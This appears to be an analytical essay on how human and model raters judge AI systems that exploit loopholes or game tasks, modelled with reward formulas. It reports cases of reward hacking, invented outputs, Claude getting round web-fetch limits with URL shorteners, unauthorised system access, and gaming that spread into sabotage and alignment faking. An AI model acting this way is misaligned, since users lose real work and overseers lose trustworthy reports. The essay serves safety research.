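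Model judges can also be lenient about ordinary rules. *AIReg-Bench* (2025) compared how ten models and human experts rated AI systems' compliance with articles of the EU's AI Act, based on 120 excerpts from technical documentation. Gemini 2.5 Pro came within one point of the experts' median rating on all but seven excerpts. Some of the other models tended to give higher compliance scores than the experts, even though their instructions were meant to discourage excessive agreement. The excerpts weren't about gaming, but a model that overrates compliance would presumably also be too ready to accept a loophole as compliant.

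Developers can counter some of these habits in the judge's instructions. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) includes instructions for the judge to look at what a response does and disregard what it claims to do. The judge then scores how strongly the response shows reward hacking from 0 to 10, where 7 means that it makes little genuine attempt at the task. The developer still has to decide how lenient to be, by choosing how much to reduce the reward for a given score.

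### Do language models rate loopholes as people do?

If developers use models in place of human raters, they need to know whether the models share the human view that using a loophole is better than refusing. *Comparing the Evaluation and Production of Loophole Behavior* (Murthy, Parece and colleagues, 2023) tested this with eight language models, using stories in which a parent, boss or other superior gives an instruction. It compared the models' answers with 180 US adults' ratings of trouble, upset and humour.

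Most of the models predicted that a loophole would bring less trouble than refusal. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, came closest to the human ratings, while many of the others overestimated how much trouble a person would get into for complying. Fewer models got the ratings of upset right, and none reliably identified that a loophole might be funny. This pattern is weak evidence that a judge can rate loopholes more mildly without finding them funny, but the models may just have learned from ordinary writing which kinds of behaviour get people into trouble.

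Those models are several generations old, and no newer ones seem to have rated the same stories. In 2025, Choi and colleagues used the stories to test what later models would do themselves, not how they would judge someone else. The closest recent work is *Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025), which gave language models cases like the house with the ban on shoes, where the letter and the spirit of a rule conflict. Earlier studies had found that models' verdicts on such cases correlate very highly with people's. But one model's answers to the same question vary less than those of a group of people.

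This matters most for questions that divide people, such as whether a moral loophole is worse than a refusal. A model that leaned slightly towards the majority view might judge refusal to be worse nearly every time, even though a third of people don't share that view.

### How much does recognised gaming cost?

A search of papers from 2025 and 2026 found no study of how heavily human raters penalise gaming they have recognised, though one may exist. The closest evidence comes from Jiang and colleagues, whose single annotator let five edited test files pass, and from Deshpande and colleagues, who found excuses in model judges rather than people.

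The experiment wouldn't be hard to run. Raters could first learn that the file is empty and then read three responses to the request for a summary. In one, the model invents a summary. In another, it reports that the file is empty, and in the third it just declines to help. Raters would score each response separately and also choose between them in pairs, because the two formats led to such different judgments of the moral loopholes. Other tasks could vary how much harm the gaming does, from a made-up summary that nobody will read to a faked test of medical software.

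It isn't obvious how the raters would judge these responses. Based on the household stories, they might rank a harmless trick slightly above a flat refusal. But an invented summary is also a lie, and people who feel deceived may care little about whether it technically fits the request. The household stories include no close equivalent of the honest report, which raters might admire for its candour or mark down for containing no summary.

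## What lenient ratings would do to an AI system in training

Nobody seems to have trained an AI system on people's judgments of loopholes, so any estimate of the effect has to start from the household stories. Putting the numbers from those stories into the formulas developers use can illustrate the effect but not forecast it, though it shows fairly clearly which conditions matter.

### From choices to rewards

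Raters usually choose between two responses, and the reward model has to turn those choices into scores. The usual method is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians developed to rank things from paired comparisons. It gives each response a score, r, and puts the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B at

1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A response that scores one unit higher than the other wins 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three units higher wins 95%. These rates depend only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten units to every score would not change them.

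The formula also works backwards. If raters prefer A with probability P, its lead is the natural logarithm of P/(1 − P). When Parece and colleagues made people choose which act would bring more trouble, people picked the loophole about 15% of the time in neutral stories and 32% of the time in moral ones. To a reward model, this means that the loophole beat open refusal 85% and 68% of the time. The model would score the loophole about 1.70 units above refusal in neutral situations and 0.75 units above it in moral ones. (These figures come from the unrounded shares. Exactly 15% would give 1.73.)

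This calculation assumes that "more trouble" means "worse". Participants predicted how much trouble a person would get into with the speaker, whereas a rater says which response is better. Someone could expect Omar's housemate to be angrier about an open refusal and still prefer an AI system that refuses openly.

Training can magnify even a lead of 0.75. Developers usually limit how far a system may drift from its original behaviour, and a number called β sets how strict the limit is. In the idealised procedure, training multiplies the odds of one response over another by exp(lead/β). Suppose a system starts out refusing openly ten times for every loophole, and β is 0.2. A lead of 1.70 multiplies the odds of a loophole by about 4,900, so the system ends up with about 490 loopholes for every refusal. A lead of 0.75 multiplies them by about 42, so it ends up with about four. Real training stops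 short of this ideal, and a reward model only approximates what raters think. Still, raters' extra severity towards moral loopholes would only slow the shift. It would reverse only if most raters preferred the refusal.

The gap between two responses' Bradley-Terry scores also depends on what share of raters prefer one to the other, regardless of how strongly they prefer it. This is why forced choices made the leniency in the moral stories look larger than the ratings did. If 99 raters in 100 slightly prefer a response, it leads by 4.6 units. If raters split 60 to 40, the lead is only 0.4 units, even if they care passionately about the choice.

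The lower figure for moral situations also helps only if the system can tell them apart from neutral ones. In Choi and colleagues' experiment where a user asks for "some" objects, the models that exploited the loophole did so whether they had ten objects or 10,000, and whether the objects were cheap or expensive, though a person would probably be more generous with paper clips than with gold rings. Those models date from 2024 and 2025, and the researchers gave them a conflicting goal instead of training them on ratings. Still, the result suggests that a habit learned on harmless requests might carry over to serious ones.

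### When raters miss the trick

Raters of real AI systems often can't recognize a loophole as easily as people choosing between two endings of a story can. The evaluators who accepted wrong answers and faulty programs are an example. A second illustration takes this into account.

The penalties are the ratings of trouble from the neutral stories: 0 for compliance, 4.30 for gaming the task and 5.44 for open refusal. Raters notice gaming with probability d, and otherwise mistake it for compliance and give no penalty. The average penalty for gaming is therefore 4.30 × d. Raters give an admission of failure the same penalty as open refusal, except in the last row of the table.

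| Raters | Average penalty for gaming | Penalty for admitting failure |
|---|---|---|
| Notice half of gaming, lenient | 2.15 | 5.44 |
| Notice half of gaming, not lenient | 2.72 | 5.44 |
| Notice 90% of gaming, lenient | 3.87 | 5.44 |
| Notice 90% of gaming, not lenient | 4.90 | 5.44 |
| Notice half of gaming, lenient, but go easier on admissions | 2.15 | 2.00 |

Noticing 90% of cases of gaming instead of half raises the average penalty by 1.72, about three times the 0.57 increase from ending the leniency. A developer who had to choose should probably improve checking before asking raters to be stricter.

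However, gaming still has a lower expected penalty than admitting failure in the first four rows. Raters always see an admission but only sometimes see a trick, so equal penalties favour the trick unless raters catch every case. Admitting failure is the better option only when its penalty is lower than the penalty for gaming multiplied by d, a condition the last row narrowly meets.

These numbers shouldn't be taken literally, since they measure how annoyed a housemate would be, from 0 to 10. Their order is more reliable because it depends only on refusal being visible, gaming being partly hidden, and raters judging the two fairly similarly once they see them.

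### When leniency changes the outcome

Leniency hardly matters when a system can easily do what the user wants, because even lenient raters penalize exploiting a loophole somewhat, and they don't penalize real compliance at all.

The choice is harder when an honest attempt might fail. Suppose the system must commit in advance to either an honest attempt or a trick, and raters penalise a failed attempt as much as a refusal. An honest attempt that succeeds with probability p then has an average penalty of 5.44 × (1 − p). If lenient raters notice half of all gaming, the honest attempt has the lower average penalty when p is above 60%. Without the leniency, the threshold falls to 50%, so ending it changes the better choice only for tasks with a 50% to 60% chance of success. If lenient raters noticed 90% of gaming, the threshold would fall to 29%.

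A system that can try first and decide afterwards will attempt most things honestly. It has to choose between gaming the task and admitting that it couldn't do it only when the attempt fails, which always happens on impossible tasks. Leniency toward gaming can determine which option is better for the system if raters are already fairly kind to admissions. Suppose the penalty for an admission is 2.50 and raters notice half of all gaming. The average penalty for gaming is then 2.15 with lenient raters and 2.72 with strict ones, so gaming is the better option only when raters are lenient.

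### Is "I could not do this" a refusal?

The penalty of 5.44 is for open refusal, so it overestimates the penalty for honestly reporting an empty file if raters distinguish between the two. Raters with a hundred pairs of responses to rate may not take the time to do so.

The closest evidence is on how AI systems behave when told that failing is acceptable. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested models in three settings where none could do the task properly. One was the batch of written tasks with an empty file, and the other two were sets of easy and hard programming problems in which one of the tests expected a wrong answer. In the first setting, the researchers added an instruction to skip any task the model couldn't solve and finish the rest. Gaming fell below 3% for every model except Grok, whose rate fell to 7%. In the programming settings, they offered a command for giving up, which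 worked less well. Across the three settings, models from OpenAI and xAI gamed much less when they were allowed to skip or give up, while the others gamed about as much as before or slightly more.

For some systems, part of the problem seems to be that the instructions leave no acceptable way to fail. But the experiment tested models that had already finished training, so it shows only how they respond to permission to fail. It's only a guess that rating honest failure more kindly during training would teach the same behaviour.

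Researchers could test whether raters treat an honest report of failure as a refusal by having them compare the honest report, a flat refusal and the invented summary. One group of raters would see that the file is empty, a second would see that it contains an article, and a third wouldn't see the file.

In the first group, raters who treat the report and the refusal as equivalent should choose each about equally often. Raters who value honesty should strongly prefer the report in the first group but lose that preference in the second, where the report is false. The third group is probably the most important, because many real raters are in its position. If its members prefer the report only because it sounds more polite, their ratings would reward any system that claimed it couldn't do something.

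The Bradley-Terry formula would then put all three responses on one scale and show how far the invented summary leads the honest report, which is the quantity that matters for training. About 400 independent answers would be enough to estimate each share to within five percentage points, but as with the household stories, adding tasks would help more than adding raters.

### The ranking that developers want

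At least one developer, Microsoft AI, wants its models to prefer an open failure to a loophole, which conflicts with the ranking from the household stories. Its draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, published in September 2026, requires a model to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026).

*Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the draft also bars models from hiding their reasoning. That rule could matter as much as the first one, because a rater who can read how a model reached its answer is more likely to notice a trick. But Microsoft hasn't trained any models on the code yet. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document meant to guide development in 2027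 and beyond. Even then, raters will have to turn the code into scores. If those raters share the intuitions of the people who judged Omar, a model trained on their scores could learn the opposite of what the code says.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases from testing and everyday work inside the company in which Claude worked around restrictions in the middle of a task. It sometimes did this to reach data that required an access token or a fee. It also used URL-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. In both kinds of case, the honest alternative was to stop and report that the data was out of reach.

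The URL-shortening cases come closest to loopholes. Claude gave the tool an address it would accept, but defeated the purpose of restricting addresses. A rater who saw only the finished answer would see the information the user wanted but not how Claude got it. A rater who read the full record might call the workaround resourceful, since it caused no obvious harm. Adults are most lenient in harmless-looking situations like this.

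Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world effect. It still cut off web access in all its internal tests, according to *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026). Five weeks earlier, it had responded to more serious incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed these partly to the models' "willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task". Lenient ratings are one possible source of that willingness, but others don't involve human raters.

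Automatic rewards are an obvious source of gaming. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after training that rewarded them for solving problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics and programming. Gaming increased in every pair, by 32% to 170%. On average it rose by 301% in the programming settings and by 43% elsewhere. A program that checks answers is neither lenient nor strict about tricks it can't detect, so it behaves like a rater with d close to zero. Making people stricter would not reduce the gaming that automatic rewards cause.

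### When gaming spreads

Developers could perhaps tolerate some gaming if it stayed within the tasks that rewarded it. MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about particular tricks, such as ending a program early so that its tests appeared to pass, then trained it on real programming tasks from Anthropic that were vulnerable to those tricks.

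As expected, the model learned to game the tasks. It also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It cooperated with malicious users, pretended to share its developers' aims while reasoning about other goals, and tried to sabotage code, including code for the study itself. After the researchers added ordinary training on human preferences in chat conversations, the model behaved well in chat but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

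The researchers then changed the training instructions to present gaming as acceptable. The model still gamed more than 99% of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75% to 90%. One explanation is that rewarding a forbidden trick also strengthens whatever in the model is associated with breaking rules, while rewarding a permitted trick strengthens little beyond the trick itself.

Permission also turns exploiting a loophole into compliance. If the housemate says that Omar may get around her request however he likes, bouncing the ball in the living room no longer defeats her purpose. This suggests that lenient ratings do the most damage when the instructions forbid gaming, because the system is then rewarded for ignoring a written ban. That is roughly the combination that went wrong in the experiment. A developer who expects raters to accept some harmless shortcuts might do better to allow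 those shortcuts explicitly.

This remedy has limits. The model kept gaming almost all the time, which is no use to somebody who wants a working program. The rewards also came from automatic tests, and the researchers had chosen tasks they knew the model could cheat on. Occasional lenient ratings from people might have a much weaker effect, or no measurable effect.

### Better instructions for raters

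Developers could start by telling raters what each request is for. A rater who sees only "summarise this article" has to guess how much a made-up detail matters, but would know if the request added "so that I can decide whether to cite it". Raters also need to know that they should enforce the user's purpose even when they find it fussy. In the experiments on rules with good and bad purposes, people held a loophole against someone mainly when they approved of the purpose it defeated, so raters may be lenient when an AI system exploits a loophole in an instruction they find pointless.

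Scoring the result and the method separately would also help. With a single overall score, a summary's fluency can make up for its dishonesty. Raters would instead judge whether the user got what they needed, then whether the system used an acceptable method. The invented summary should fail both tests, while the honest report fails only the first. The developer can then decide how much the method should count, instead of leaving that to each rater. Separate scores take longer, and the method score is useless unless raters can see a record of what the system did.

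Giving credit for admitted failure looks the most promising in the illustration, because it was the only change in the table that made the expected penalty for honesty lower than the one for gaming. If raters notice half of all gaming and penalise it by 4.30, the penalty for an honest failure has to be less than 2.15. It should still be above zero, or the system gains nothing by attempting a difficult task. A developer could set this penalty directly from the two scores, without asking raters to feel differently about an apology.

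Such credit creates another loophole, since a system could learn to say "I couldn't do this" about tasks it could have done. Developers would need to mix in tasks that they know are possible and penalise false claims of failure on those. They would also have to control which responses reach the raters, because instructions to raters cannot correct for ratings that a system prevents people from giving. In one of the tests by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues, a model working in customer service was told to give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The researchers counted it as gaming if the model withheld the link from rude customers more often than from friendly ones.
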